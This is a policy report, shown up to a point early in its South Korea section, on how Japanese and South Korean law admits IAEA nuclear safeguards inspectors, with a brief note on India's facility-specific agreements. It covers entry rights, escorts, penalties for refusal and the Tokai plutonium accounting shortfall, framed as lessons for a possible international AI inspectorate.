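# How Japan, South Korea and India admit international inspectors under domestic law, and what this means for inspecting AI facilities

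## What an international inspection needs from domestic law

International inspection means sending officials from an international organisation or another state to check on the spot whether a country keeps a treaty commitment. Nuclear safeguards are its most developed form. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, visit reactors, fuel plants and laboratories, audit the accounts of nuclear material there and take their own measurements, to verify that the material does not go into weapons. Japan, South Korea and India all admit these inspectors, though on different terms, and also admit inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The idea has lately spread to artificial intelligence. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) recommends laying the groundwork for an international AI inspectorate, whose staff would presumably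 have to enter data centres.

An inspection treaty binds the state, but a private company that took no part in the negotiations often owns the building and records and employs the staff. Under the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the model for most safeguards agreements, the state must "take the necessary steps to ensure that Agency inspectors can effectively discharge their functions". Each state decides what those steps are. If a plant manager refuses to open a door for inspectors and no domestic law requires the manager to do so, the state is in breach of its agreement, but the manager may not have broken any law.

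### From the treaty to the plant gate

An international inspection first needs the state's consent. A safeguards agreement on the 1972 model enters into force when the IAEA receives written notice that the state has met its "statutory and constitutional requirements", so its parliament can pass any necessary law beforehand.

The state must then accept each inspector individually. The IAEA's Director General sends the state the name, qualifications, nationality and grade of each proposed official, and the state has 30 days to answer. If the state objects, then or at any later time, the IAEA must propose someone else. Only repeated refusals that impede inspections go to the IAEA's Board of Governors, the committee of member states that supervises safeguards. An official whom the state accepts becomes a designated inspector, and the state must grant any visa the inspector needs "as quickly as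 possible".

Inspectors also need privileges and immunities, chiefly protection from lawsuits and prosecution for their official acts. Many states grant these under a separate treaty, the Agreement on the Privileges and Immunities of the Agency. Other states must grant enough for inspectors to work effectively.

The steps so far involve only the state and the IAEA. An inspection also needs domestic law to give inspectors a power to enter, require the occupier to let them in and help them, and penalise refusal. The IAEA's *Handbook on Nuclear Law: Implementing Legislation* (2010) contains model clauses that governments can adapt. One gives designated inspectors "access to any location or facility as provided for" in the state's agreements. Another obliges "any person performing activities subject to the safeguards agreement" to allow the measures that the IAEA considers necessary, and a third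 obliges licence holders to permit inspections "without hindrance".

The right of entry in these clauses extends to every place the agreements cover, but the duty to allow inspection falls only on licence holders and on people whose own activities are subject to safeguards. The owner of a warehouse beside a nuclear site may be neither, yet the IAEA can in some circumstances ask to take samples there. The draft safeguards clauses also contain no penalty. The IAEA lists enforcement measures among the basic elements of a safeguards law, but a legislature has to choose the fine or prison term itself. It also has to decide whether officials may enter against the occupier's will and whether they need a judge's warrant.

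American law shows how a treaty's terms can be translated into domestic law. Under the U.S. Code (title 22, section 8122), the IAEA's short-notice visits may take place only after the US government has issued "an actual written notice" to the owner, operator, occupant or agent in charge. This is in addition to the notice to the state that the treaty requires.

Both international inspectors and the government officials who accompany them need to keep a company's secrets. The IAEA promises to protect commercial and industrial secrets and to publish almost nothing. Under the 1972 model, a state can also ask the IAEA to study especially sensitive design information on the state's own premises, so that the documents never go to Vienna. A company would still want to know whether its own government's officials, who see the same things, owe it the same confidentiality, which only domestic law can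 settle.

An international inspection needs a government body to coordinate it. In its 2016 guidance for states, the IAEA calls for an independent national safeguards authority with legal powers, and for "legally enforceable" channels between that authority and other ministries. It gives the example of a university laboratory that does research related to nuclear fuel without any nuclear material. An education ministry may be the only part of government that supervises the laboratory, and the nuclear regulator may have no authority there.

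### Three model agreements

The IAEA has used three model texts, which specialists refer to by document number: INFCIRC/66 from the 1960s, INFCIRC/153 from 1972 and INFCIRC/540 from 1997. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) contains all three.

Under INFCIRC/66, safeguards attach to particular items, such as a reactor that a foreign supplier sold on condition of inspection, fuel that the state chose to submit, or plutonium that the reactor later made from that fuel. The state undertakes, in the words of an IAEA paper for its General Conference, that these items will not "further any military purpose". Inspectors may audit records, measure and sample the safeguarded material, and check the plant's instruments and operations, but they have no right to enter an unlisted building next door. If a reprocessing plant,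 which separates plutonium from used fuel, is not under safeguards but takes in some safeguarded fuel, the state and the IAEA may also agree to limit inspectors to the fuel store until that fuel moves further into the plant. India's agreements are of this facility-specific kind.

INFCIRC/153 is the model for a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which Japan and South Korea have. It covers all nuclear material in all peaceful activities in the state's territory or under its control. That sounds like a right to go anywhere, but the access rules are much narrower:

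- For routine inspections, inspectors may go only to "strategic points", the measuring and monitoring locations that the state and the IAEA have written into detailed side agreements called Subsidiary Arrangements, and may see the records that the state must keep.
- For ad hoc inspections, which mainly check the state's first declaration of its material, they may go wherever that declaration or the first inspections indicate that material is present.
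- For special inspections, when the IAEA finds the state's information inadequate, they may go to further places, but "in agreement with the State". The Board can demand urgent action if the two disagree.

The IAEA gives 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice at most others. It may also carry out some routine inspections unannounced, at random.

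The amount of inspection also has ceilings, which a plant operator can work out in advance. They use a unit called the effective kilogram. Plutonium counts at its full weight and enriched uranium at its weight times the square of its enrichment, so a tonne of uranium at 5% counts as 2.5 effective kilograms. A site with no more than five effective kilograms gets at most one routine inspection a year. For a larger plant with plutonium or uranium above 5%, the annual maximum is 30 × √E inspector-days, where E is the plant's stock or yearly throughput in effective kilograms, whichever is greater. The maximum is never less than 450 days, so the formula raises it only above 225 effective kilograms. For reactors, the allowance is 50 inspector-days each, pooled across the state.

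Under the 1972 model, inspectors may examine records, make independent measurements, test instruments and, where the parties have agreed, apply seals and install cameras. They may not operate the plant or give orders to its staff. If they want a valve opened or a container moved, they have to ask the operator. An inspection therefore depends on help from private employees as well as access, and a domestic law that only requires occupiers not to obstruct inspectors would leave the inspectors unable to finish some of their work.

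Inspections under INFCIRC/153 were weak at detecting undeclared material. In February 1992, after the discovery of a secret weapons programme in Iraq, the Board affirmed that comprehensive agreements cover material a state should have declared as well as material it did declare. But inspectors who mostly visit agreed measuring points cannot easily find a hidden laboratory, so in May 1997 the Board approved the model Additional Protocol, INFCIRC/540, to widen what states declare and where inspectors may go.

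### Access under the model Additional Protocol

A state that accepts an Additional Protocol declares its nuclear material and also describes every building on each nuclear site, its fuel-cycle research (even when no nuclear material is involved), and firms that make certain equipment, such as rotor tubes for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Many of those firms need no nuclear licence. The protocol also gives inspectors "complementary access" to places beyond those open to routine inspection. Articles 5 and 6 of the text in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies collection set out the places and the permitted activities.

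| Place | What the state owes | What inspectors may do |
|---|---|---|
| Any place on a nuclear site; decommissioned facilities | Access | Look, take environmental samples, use radiation detectors, apply seals |
| Uranium mines; declared stocks of raw, exempted or waste material | Access | Look, count items, measure and sample, use detectors, examine records of the material |
| Declared research sites, equipment makers and equipment importers | Access or, if the state is "unable", every reasonable effort by other means | Look, take environmental samples, use detectors, examine relevant production and shipping records |
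| Any other location that the IAEA specifies | The same, including access to adjacent locations | Take environmental samples; look and use detectors if the samples leave the question open |

For private premises, much depends on the word "unable". On a nuclear site, the state's duty to provide access is unconditional. At a machine shop or a private laboratory, a state whose law gave it no power to compel entry could plausibly say that it was unable to provide access, and could offer an alternative without breaching the protocol. The drafters seem to have expected governments to have limited power over companies elsewhere too, since a state need only make "every reasonable effort" to supply information about some sensitive research that it neither funds nor authorises. A state with a strong domestic power of entry can no longer say it is unable to provide access, so in practice it owes the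 IAEA more than a state without one.

None of the lists of activities mentions interviewing staff or copying computer files. The IAEA may also use "other objective measures", but in most places these must have proved technically feasible, the Board must have approved them, and the IAEA must first consult the state.

Article 4 of the Additional Protocol governs when and why the IAEA may visit. The IAEA may not verify a state's declarations "mechanistically or systematically". It may choose places on a site selectively to check that nothing undeclared is there. It may visit research sites, equipment makers and places outside the declarations only to resolve a question or an inconsistency. The IAEA normally gives the state a chance to explain before requesting access, unless delay would defeat the purpose of the visit.

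The IAEA must give at least 24 hours' written notice, stating its reasons and the activities it plans. If inspectors are already at a site for a routine or ad hoc inspection, or to check its design, the IAEA may ask to see any other place on that site with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. Visits take place during regular working hours unless the state agrees otherwise. The state may send its own officials with the inspectors, provided this does not delay or impede them.

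The state has two hours from the IAEA's notification, which leaves little time for domestic procedure. An official has to reach the operator and, if the state wants an escort present, get one to the building. If the law required a court order for each visit, it would be hard to get one in time.

Article 7 protects sensitive information at a site through managed access. If the state asks, it and the IAEA must arrange access in a way that protects commercially sensitive information, keeps weapons-related knowledge from spreading, or meets safety and security rules. Inspectors might, for instance, view a room with one machine covered. The arrangements may not stop the IAEA from doing what it needs to give "credible assurance" that no undeclared material or activity is present. Only the state has the right to ask, so a company that fears for a trade secret has to persuade its government to do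 so, and it has a firm claim to that help only if domestic law provides one. The state can also identify sensitive places in advance when it files its declarations, which would help avoid disputes when inspectors arrive.

Articles 11 and 12 of the Additional Protocol speed up the designation of inspectors and the issue of their visas. Under INFCIRC/153, the IAEA needs the state to accept each inspector. Under the protocol, an official approved by the Board becomes a designated inspector unless the state objects within three months of the IAEA's notification. The state must issue any visa an inspector needs within a month of the request, and the visa must allow multiple entries and be valid for at least a year. This lets inspectors travel at short notice without applying for a visa before every trip.

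### Six questions for each state

The treaty texts are largely standard, so the countries differ mostly in their statutes and in how officials apply them. Six questions show those differences.

1. Who may enter? A law may admit IAEA inspectors in their own right, or only as companions of national officials. It may also name the IAEA specifically, in which case inspectors from a new organisation could not rely on it. Nor could inspectors from a rival government, who are common elsewhere in arms control: Chennery and colleagues looked at 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements and found that the parties inspect each other in 58 of the 61 bilateral ones.
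2. Where? The answer may be listed facilities, all licensed premises, or any place that the treaty covers, including the property of people who hold no licence.
3. With what notice? The notice that matters to an occupier is the one from its own government, which may come much later than the IAEA's notice to the state.
4. Accompanied by whom? The model texts make attendance by a national official an option for the state. A statute can turn it into a condition of entry, and then an absent official can hold up an inspection.
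5. With what powers? Looking, measuring, sampling, reading records and questioning staff are separate powers, and a statute may grant some and omit others.
6. What happens on refusal? The occupier may face a fine, prison, the loss of a licence or forced entry, or nothing at all.

A refusal also has consequences for the state, though these can be slow. If the IAEA cannot verify that no material has been diverted, the Board may report the state to the other members and to the UN Security Council. In January, the IAEA warned Iran, which has had a comprehensive agreement since 1974, that without declarations, reports and access it could not conclude that declared material remained in peaceful use (IAEA, 2026). Iran replied in February that military attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards legally untenable. Penalising a plant manager would not help there, because the state itself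 is refusing. Domestic law matters when the government is willing to admit inspectors but the occupier refuses or the government has no power to act.

Japan, South Korea and India have all agreed to IAEA inspection in the agreements below. The dates come from the IAEA's status list and the Center for Nonproliferation Studies collection, cross-checked against the centre's separate inventory, *IAEA Membership, Safeguards Agreements, and Additional Protocols* (2021). A protocol can take effect on signature or once the state has met its domestic legal requirements. The protocols took effect about a year after signature in Japan and around five years after signature in South Korea and India. Japan used the interval to change its law. Amendments to its nuclear law took effect at the same time as the protocol, according to the Nuclear Material Control Center, the Japanese foundation that supports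 the government on safeguards.

| State | Safeguards agreements in force | Type | Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | INFCIRC/255 (2 December 1977) | Comprehensive | Signed 4 December 1998; in force 16 December 1999 |
| South Korea | INFCIRC/236 (14 November 1975) | Comprehensive | Signed 21 June 1999; in force 19 February 2004 |
| India | INFCIRC/754 (11 May 2009) and five older agreements, INFCIRC/211, 260, 360, 374 and 433 (1971 to 1994) | Facility-specific | Signed 15 May 2009; in force 25 July 2014; India's own, narrower text |

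## Japan: a statute that gives IAEA inspectors a right of entry

Article 68 of Japan's Reactor Regulation Act gives IAEA inspectors themselves a right of entry, provided a Japanese escort accompanies them. Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) licenses and inspects nuclear sites under the same Act. The Justice Ministry's English text, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on the Regulation of Nuclear Source Material, Nuclear Fuel Material* (1957), includes amendments up to 2019. A newer text from Japanese Law Translation includes amendments up to 2023 and has the same wording in the paragraphs on the IAEA.

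Article 68 contains two rights of entry because Japan took on its inspection duties in stages. It first accepted safeguards under cooperation agreements with other countries, as the Nuclear Material Control Center recounts, then ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in June 1976 and brought its comprehensive safeguards agreement into force in December 1977. Paragraph 7 gives inspectors a right of entry under all these agreements. The Additional Protocol of 1998 required access to places that paragraph 7 did not cover. Japan added provisions for the protocol to the Act on 16 June 1999, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Legislation in OECD and NEA Countries* (2024), six months before the protocol took effect. Paragraph 8 contains the wider right of entry.

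Paragraph 7 allows entry only "within the scope specified in international agreements", a term that Article 2(12) defines to include the safeguards agreement and nuclear cooperation agreements but exclude the Additional Protocol. Without paragraph 8, the Act would therefore provide no basis for the IAEA's complementary access under the Protocol.

### Entry wherever there is safeguarded material

Under paragraph 7, a person the IAEA designates may enter the office, factory or place of activity of anyone who holds "international controlled material". That term covers nuclear material, reactors and other equipment that Japan has agreed to keep under safeguards or similar controls. The inspector may examine "books, documents and any other necessary articles", question "relevant persons" and request samples, "limited to the minimum amount necessary for tests".

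Universities and hospitals with small quantities of controlled material also need the NRA's permission and must report on the material. The Nuclear Material Control Center (2026) processes their reports. Paragraph 7 applies to them as it does to a reactor operator.

Paragraph 7 gives the same right to "a person designated by the government of the State supplying international controlled material". So Japanese law already lets another government's inspectors into private buildings, but only where there is material or equipment covered by an agreement with that government. In about 2008 the Nuclear Material Control Center listed such agreements with the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Canada, Australia, China and Euratom, the European atomic energy community. The Center also prepares reports for these suppliers that break down Japan's stocks by country of supply. Under Article 61-9,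 the NRA may order a holder to return or transfer material if the agreement ends or if the supplier exercises a first right to buy it back.

Supplier states' inspectors have fewer powers than the IAEA's. They cannot use paragraph 8, and the paragraphs on seals and cameras mention only the IAEA and the NRA.

### Entry to any other place

Paragraph 8 lets IAEA inspectors enter the premises of holders of controlled material "or any other place designated by the International Atomic Energy Agency". The occupier of a designated place need not have a licence or any nuclear material. A machine shop, a software company's office or a warehouse beside a nuclear site could be designated, and the paragraph makes no exception for private homes. The paragraph goes further than the IAEA's model clauses, which impose a duty to allow inspection.

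The Act limits this very broad right with the phrase "within the scope specified by the Additional Protocol". Japan tied the inspectors' domestic powers to the treaty instead of copying the protocol's rules on reasons, notice and permitted activities into the Act. Whether an inspector may enter a particular warehouse is therefore partly a question of treaty law. An occupier facing a fine for refusal could presumably argue in court that the IAEA had no ground for the visit under the protocol. But if the protocol allows a visit, the occupier cannot object that the Act fails to mention premises of that kind.

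Paragraph 8 lets IAEA inspectors examine documents and articles and request samples but, unlike paragraph 7, gives them no power to question anyone. The protocol does not mention interviews either. Inspectors on a complementary access visit can still ask questions, and staff will often answer. However, Article 80 does not penalise silence or a false answer to an IAEA inspector on such a visit, although it penalises both during a paragraph 7 inspection.

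### The Japanese escort

IAEA inspectors enter "under the attendance of" a Japanese representative. For paragraph 7 inspections, this can be a staff member of the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) or an inspector from the organisation to which the NRA delegates safeguards inspections, currently the Nuclear Material Control Center. For complementary access, it must be an NRA staff member. An official chosen by the Minister for Foreign Affairs must also attend in cases set out in a Cabinet Order. The NRA's *Outline of Nuclear Regulation of Japan* (2015) explains that the Cabinet issues such orders without the approval of the Diet, Japan's parliament. The government can therefore change when this official must attend without going back to the Diet.

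An NRA official's attendance is optional under the model protocol, but Article 68 makes it a condition of the right to enter. If no NRA official arrived, the IAEA inspectors would have no power under paragraph 8, and an occupier who sent them away would probably commit no offence.

The condition is hardest to meet when inspectors are already at a site and ask, with two hours' notice, to see another building there. If the only escort that day is an inspector from the Center, paragraph 8 does not apply until an NRA staff member reaches the site. The nuclear complex at Tokai is about 130 kilometres from Tokyo, and Rokkasho is much further, at the northern end of Japan's main island. Meeting the deadline therefore depends on where the NRA stations its staff.

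The NRA also has its own right of entry in support of the IAEA. Under Article 68(4), its staff may enter the premises of holders of controlled material "or any other places", either to give the IAEA an explanation that the protocol requires or to ensure that a complementary access visit takes place. They may examine documents, request samples and question people. The range of places is as broad as in paragraph 8, so NRA staff can enter anywhere an IAEA inspector can.

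The NRA official is meant to inspect as well as escort. The Nuclear Regulation Authority's *国際規制物資の使用等に関する規則の一部を改正する規則（案）等及びこれらに対する意見募集の結果について* (2021) contains draft procedures for safeguards visits, which the NRA's secretariat put forward in February 2021. Under these procedures, NRA staff carry out their own inspection at the same time as the IAEA's, using Article 68(1) or 68(4). Their tasks include examining any records, questioning any staff and taking any samples that the IAEA has listed in its notification. This largely makes up for the IAEA inspectors' lack of a power to question people. If the IAEA gives notice that it wants an engineer to explain a purchase, the NRA official can ask about it under Article 68(4), and an engineer who refuses to answer or lies faces a fine of up to 1 million yen.

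Article 68 does not require notice to the occupier, but the draft procedures require the NRA to forward the IAEA's notification to the occupier before the visit, with the date and time and the names of the NRA staff. They set no minimum notice period because the timing depends on the IAEA. The notification also helps the occupier protect its secrets, since the occupier can work out from it what the inspectors may see and ask the government to request managed access. The Act has no managed access procedure of its own and gives the occupier no right to insist on managed access.

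The rules on how Japanese escorts must treat a company's secrets depend on who the escort is. Inspectors from the Center face up to a year's imprisonment or a fine of up to 500,000 yen if they disclose secrets they learn in safeguards inspections. For state officials, the Act's confidentiality rule, Article 68-2, covers only secrets about the physical protection of nuclear material, so a company that wants to protect a manufacturing process has to rely on general civil service law. The Act places no duty of confidentiality on IAEA inspectors, who are bound by the IAEA's undertakings to Japan.

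### The bar on criminal investigation

Article 68(6) provides that the authority under paragraphs 1 to 4, under which Japanese officials enter, "must not be construed as being granted for the purpose of criminal investigation". A similar clause in Article 61-8-2 covers the NRA's regular safeguards inspections. Neither clause covers IAEA or supplier-state inspectors under paragraphs 7 and 8, or the fitting of seals and cameras under paragraphs 10 to 13.

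The gap may matter little, because a foreign inspector has no police powers in Japan and does not build criminal cases there. But an occupier who must open files to the IAEA would want to know whether the Japanese escort can pass the contents to a prosecutor. The bar applies to the escort's use of the paragraph 4 power to enter and carry out a parallel inspection, but the Act does not settle the matter if the escort only attended under paragraph 8. Even the express bar limits only the purpose for which officials may use their powers, and does not state that evidence they find by chance is inadmissible.

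### Reports, seals and cameras

The IAEA can learn much of what it wants to know without a visit. Under Article 67(5), the NRA may require a user of controlled material "or other persons" to report on matters the IAEA has asked about, so far as Japan needs the information to report or explain something under the Additional Protocol. As with paragraph 8, the duty can fall on a company with no nuclear licence. Failing to report, or reporting falsely, carries a fine of up to 1 million yen. The NRA can then check the answer on site under Article 68(4), with or without the IAEA.

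Under Article 61-9-4, anyone who starts an activity listed in Annex I of the protocol, such as making certain centrifuge parts, must notify the NRA within 30 days, unless the work uses controlled material and so falls under other rules. The notice covers the type, scale and location of the activity. The government therefore learns about manufacturers it does not license and can tell the IAEA where they operate.

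Paragraphs 10 to 13 of Article 68 cover seals and monitoring devices, which help inspectors check that nobody has moved material between visits. Under the safeguards agreement, NRA staff and IAEA inspectors may fit them on the premises of anyone using controlled material. Under the Additional Protocol, they may also fit them at "any other place" and use them to monitor "other substances". The rules on attendance are the same as for entry. Paragraph 14 forbids removing or damaging a seal or device "without legitimate grounds", and violators face a fine of up to 1 million yen.

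In 2021 the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) drafted a further duty for operators in the same paper as its procedures. Under the draft, a user of controlled material who discovers that a seal or device has come off or been damaged without legitimate grounds must report it immediately, then report the cause and the remedy within 30 days. Paper seals, which inspectors use for a few hours or days during a visit, are exempt. The NRA gave examples of legitimate grounds: the IAEA or the NRA removed the seal, staff broke it to escape a fire or an earthquake, or a natural event damaged it in a way that the operator could not reasonably have prevented. The needs of normal operation may also count as legitimate grounds, but forgetting that the seal was there and damage with no known cause do not.

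Operators objected during the public consultation. One commenter pointed out that the IAEA allows up to three months for its follow-up after a seal breaks, and asked the NRA to replace "immediately" with "promptly". The NRA refused, explaining that the three months apply to plants such as light-water reactors, that the period is shorter where there is plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and that Japan must in any case send the IAEA a special report at once to keep the gap in monitoring as short as possible. Another commenter wanted to exempt backup seals, and a third asked about seals on cabinets that hold design documents or standard weights. The NRA included all of these seals. It also rejected the suggestion that the IAEA and the NRA should look after their own seals, and made the operator responsible for doing so. Operators in Japan must therefore guard the inspectors' equipment and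 report on it, as well as tolerate its presence.

### The penalties for refusal

Refusing, obstructing or evading an IAEA inspection is an offence under Article 80, punishable by a fine of up to 1 million yen. A nuclear operator that refuses an NRA inspection under Article 68(1) faces up to one year's imprisonment, a fine of up to 1 million yen, or both, under Article 78. For companies, the gap is much larger. Under Article 81, a power company whose manager turns the NRA away can be fined up to 100 million yen, but the maximum for turning the IAEA away is 1 million yen.

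| What the occupier refuses or breaks | Penalty for the individual | Fine for the company |
|---|---|---|
| NRA entry to a nuclear operator's premises (68(1)), except in its role as a user of controlled material | Up to 1 year's imprisonment, a fine of up to ¥1 million, or both | Up to ¥100 million for most operators; up to ¥1 million for research reactors and permitted users of nuclear fuel |
| NRA safeguards inspection (61-8-2) | Fine of up to ¥1 million | Up to ¥1 million |
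| NRA entry in support of the IAEA (68(4)), including its questions | Fine of up to ¥1 million | Up to ¥1 million |
| IAEA or supplier-state inspection (68(7)), including questions | Fine of up to ¥1 million | Up to ¥1 million |
| IAEA complementary access (68(8)) | Fine of up to ¥1 million | Up to ¥1 million |
| A seal or monitoring device (68(14)) | Fine of up to ¥1 million | Up to ¥1 million |

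Japan's penalties for refusing an inspector seem to depend on whether the inspection is for safety or safeguards, rather than on whether the inspector is foreign. Article 78, under which refusing a safety inspector can lead to prison, excludes Article 68(1) entries that concern a person as a user of controlled material. Article 80 punishes refusal of those entries with a modest fine, and the lower penalty applies to the NRA's own safeguards inspections as well as the IAEA's. The drafting is awkward because nearly every nuclear operator is also a user of controlled material. If a court took the exclusion to cover those operators altogether, the prison term would hardly ever apply.

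A smaller gap is that Article 80 penalises breaking a seal but has no separate offence of refusing to let inspectors fit one. Prosecutors would presumably have to treat the refusal as obstruction of the inspection.

Under Article 76, the Act applies to the state, except for the provisions on fees and the chapter on penalties. A government laboratory must therefore admit IAEA inspectors on the same terms as a private one, but nobody can fine it for refusing. Penalties are less necessary for state bodies, because a ministry that refuses puts Japan in breach of its treaty directly and other ministers can order it to comply. Public corporations probably do not share the exemption, because Article 75 separately excuses some incorporated administrative agencies from fees, which would be unnecessary if the Act already treated them as the state.

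### If the occupier pays the fine and still refuses

Neither Article 68 nor the penal chapter gives anyone the power to enter by force. The Act relies on indirect compulsion, which means the occupier can physically keep inspectors out but commits an offence by doing so. In a 1972 tax case, Japan's Supreme Court accepted that a power of this type can be used without a warrant. Prosecutors could presumably bring a new charge for each refusal, but a large company could easily afford a fine of 1 million yen each time to keep a secret.

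A fine has further consequences for an occupier that needs the NRA's permission for its business. Under Article 61-4, a person who has received "a fine or severer punishment" for violating the Act cannot obtain permission to use controlled material for two years. Under Article 61-6, the NRA may withdraw an existing permission on the same ground, or suspend the use of the material for up to a year. A corporation is also disqualified if one of the officers running its business is disqualified. So a university whose responsible officer was fined for refusing IAEA inspectors could lose its right to keep nuclear material. If it ignored a suspension, the maximum fine would rise to 3 million yen.

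The consequences are harsher for a company that refines nuclear material, because any fine under the Act, including the million-yen one, is a ground for withdrawing its designation or suspending its business. Anyone who violates a suspension faces up to three years' imprisonment, and the company faces a fine of up to 300 million yen.

The NRA can also prepare for refusals by attaching conditions to a licence or permission, which Article 62-2 allows where they are necessary to implement international agreements. A condition requiring the holder to admit IAEA inspectors seems to qualify, although conditions must be the minimum necessary and must not impose an undue obligation. Violating a condition carries up to six months' imprisonment or a fine of up to 500,000 yen, and is also a ground for withdrawing permission to use controlled material.

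Suspending a business or the use of material takes time, because the NRA must first hold a hearing, which Article 69 opens to the public. Complementary access requests are measured in hours, so an occupier intent on hiding something could remove it well before the hearing. The threat to the licence therefore works mainly as a deterrent.

The threat of losing a licence has no effect on an occupier that doesn't have one, such as a machine shop that only had to notify the NRA of its work or a warehouse that never had anything to do with nuclear energy. Paragraph 8 formally applies to these places, but the only sanction there is the fine. An NRA official acting under Article 68(4) cannot force entry either.

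Japan would then have to answer to the IAEA. If the building is on a nuclear site, Japan would breach the protocol. If it is elsewhere, Japan could argue that it had used every power it had and was "unable" to provide access. The IAEA could reply that the Diet could have authorised forced entry but chose a fine instead.

### The Nuclear Material Control Center

Japan delegates much of its safeguards work to the Nuclear Material Control Center, which was founded in April 1972, when Japan was preparing to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In December 1977, three weeks after the safeguards agreement took effect, the government designated the Center to process the information that operators submit. The Center now holds about 50 years of accounting data. In December 1999, the government also designated it to carry out inspections, which it began on 1 January 2000. According to the Center, the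 Diet had changed the law that year because inspections increasingly needed expertise and staff who stayed in the job.

Under this delegation, the Nuclear Material Control Center may carry out only standardised inspections that leave no room for discretion, as its April 2022 brochure explains. Under Article 61-23-7 of the Act, the NRA issues written instructions for each inspection, giving the date, time, place and tasks. If something comes up that the instructions do not cover, the Center's inspector must tell an NRA official immediately. This may explain why the Center's inspectors can escort the IAEA on ordinary inspections but not on complementary access, where the place and the questions are hard to predict.

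The Center's inspectors work alongside the IAEA's and do much the same work. They audit the books, count items, measure material without opening it, collect samples, and fit and remove seals. Samples from most plants go to the Center's laboratory at Tokai. Samples from the large reprocessing plant at Rokkasho travel by pneumatic tube to a laboratory inside the plant that the Center and the IAEA share. The two organizations use the same equipment but draw their own conclusions, so the IAEA does not have to rely on Japan's findings.

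About 300 facilities were covered, according to the April 2022 brochure. In April 2026 the Nuclear Material Control Center had 174 officers and staff. Its budget for the 2026 financial year is 4.1 billion yen, including 3.48 billion for inspections and related analysis and 560 million for information processing. Neither the headcount nor the budget includes the NRA's own safeguards staff. The joint system also provides for inspections without the IAEA. Under the NRA's 2021 draft procedures, the safeguards office draws up a yearly plan for inspecting stocks at facilities that the IAEA does not necessarily visit every year. If the IAEA then announces a visit to one of them, the inspection becomes joint.

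### Missing plutonium at Tokai

The most serious test of Japan's safeguards system was an accounting shortfall at a plant where inspectors already had access. In January 2003 the Japanese government disclosed that the reprocessing plant at Tokai, which separated plutonium from used reactor fuel, had recovered about 206 kilograms less plutonium than expected from its records. The shortfall had built up over some 25 years and was roughly 3% of the plutonium involved. In April the government revised the figure to 59 kilograms, after allowing for plutonium that had gone into waste or decayed into another element.

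Even the lower figure was large, since the IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. But the difference does not mean that anyone took the material. Operators estimate how much plutonium is in used fuel before they dissolve it, and both the estimates and the later measurements contain errors. At a plant that handles a tonne of plutonium a year, an error of 1% amounts to 10 kilograms. Even if inspectors make full use of their powers under paragraph 7 to enter rooms, read records and question engineers, they may still be unable to tell a theft of that size from a measurement error.

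At each stocktaking, an operator reports the gap between the amount of nuclear material in its books and the amount it finds. The Nuclear Material Control Center compares this gap with the uncertainty expected from the plant's measurements and tracks it over time. The Center also checks whether the operator's instruments are as accurate as the plant's design information specifies, and compares the operator's figures with its own analysis of samples.

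Under a rule that the Nuclear Regulation Authority revised in 2021, operators must immediately report an accident that irrecoverably destroys or disperses nuclear material. For small users outside the main facilities, the threshold is 50 grams for plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and 25 kilograms for less enriched uranium or thorium. An accounting gap that measurement error can reasonably explain does not trigger this duty, whatever its size.

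Despite the Tokai shortfall, the IAEA has concluded every year since 2003 that all nuclear material in Japan remained in peaceful activities. It bases this finding, which it calls the broader conclusion, on all its evidence, including evidence from complementary access to places where there should be no plutonium.

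## South Korea: IAEA access under the Nuclear Safety Act

South Korea admits IAEA inspectors under a single paragraph, Article 98(4) of its Nuclear Safety Act. The Nuclear Safety and Security Commission (NSSC), the national regulator, enforces the Act. The Korea Institute of Nuclear Nonproliferation and Control (KINAC), a public institute under the NSSC, does most of the practical safeguards work. The Korean Law Information Center's English translation, *Nuclear Safety Act* (2020), has no legal force, but its Article 98 closely follows the Korean wording in Hyung's *원자력검사원증의 의미와 법적 근거* (2019), a KINAC presentation on inspectors' identity cards.

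The amendment of May 2026 does not appear to change these provisions. According to Asia Business Daily's *"SMR Development to Accelerate"... What Is in the Amended Nuclear Safety Act?* (2026), it introduces early reviews of new reactor designs, requires users of nuclear fuel material to appoint safety managers, and divides administrative fines into five tiers. From January 2027, it allows companies with outstanding safety management to skip that year's regular inspection. Such a company would still have to admit the IAEA, because Article 98(4) applies separately from the regular inspections.

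### Whom inspectors may visit

Article 98(4) allows people designated by the IAEA to enter the "business place, factory, ship, research facilities, sites, etc." of anyone who handles "internationally controlled materials" or does related research. They may inspect account books, documents, facilities and other articles, question the people concerned, and take the minimum samples needed for tests. They must stay "within the scope determined by international commitments", and NSSC officials must supervise them.

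Article 2(17) defines internationally controlled materials as those subject to "security measures" (evidently the translator's term for safeguards) under treaties. An ordinance of the Prime Minister lists these materials, so the government can change the list without returning to the National Assembly.

Under South Korea's law, unlike Japan's, the right of entry depends on who the occupier is. A university team that studies reprocessing without any nuclear material has to admit inspectors because it does related research. A machine shop that makes centrifuge parts has to admit them only if the ordinance counts those parts as controlled materials. A warehouse owner beside a nuclear site who has no nuclear business seems to fall outside the paragraph. If the owner refused the IAEA entry, South Korea could plausibly argue that it was "unable" to provide access under the Additional Protocol.

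In other respects, South Korean law is broader than Japan's. IAEA inspectors may question people during complementary access as well as routine inspections. Inspectors from a government that supplied controlled materials have the same powers of entry, questioning and sampling as IAEA inspectors, but only the IAEA may install seals and monitoring equipment.

### How the law changed for the Additional Protocol

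Article 7 of South Korea's 1975 safeguards agreement with the IAEA (*INFCIRC/236*) requires the government to run a national system to account for and control nuclear material. South Korea signed the Additional Protocol in June 1999, and it took effect in February 2004.

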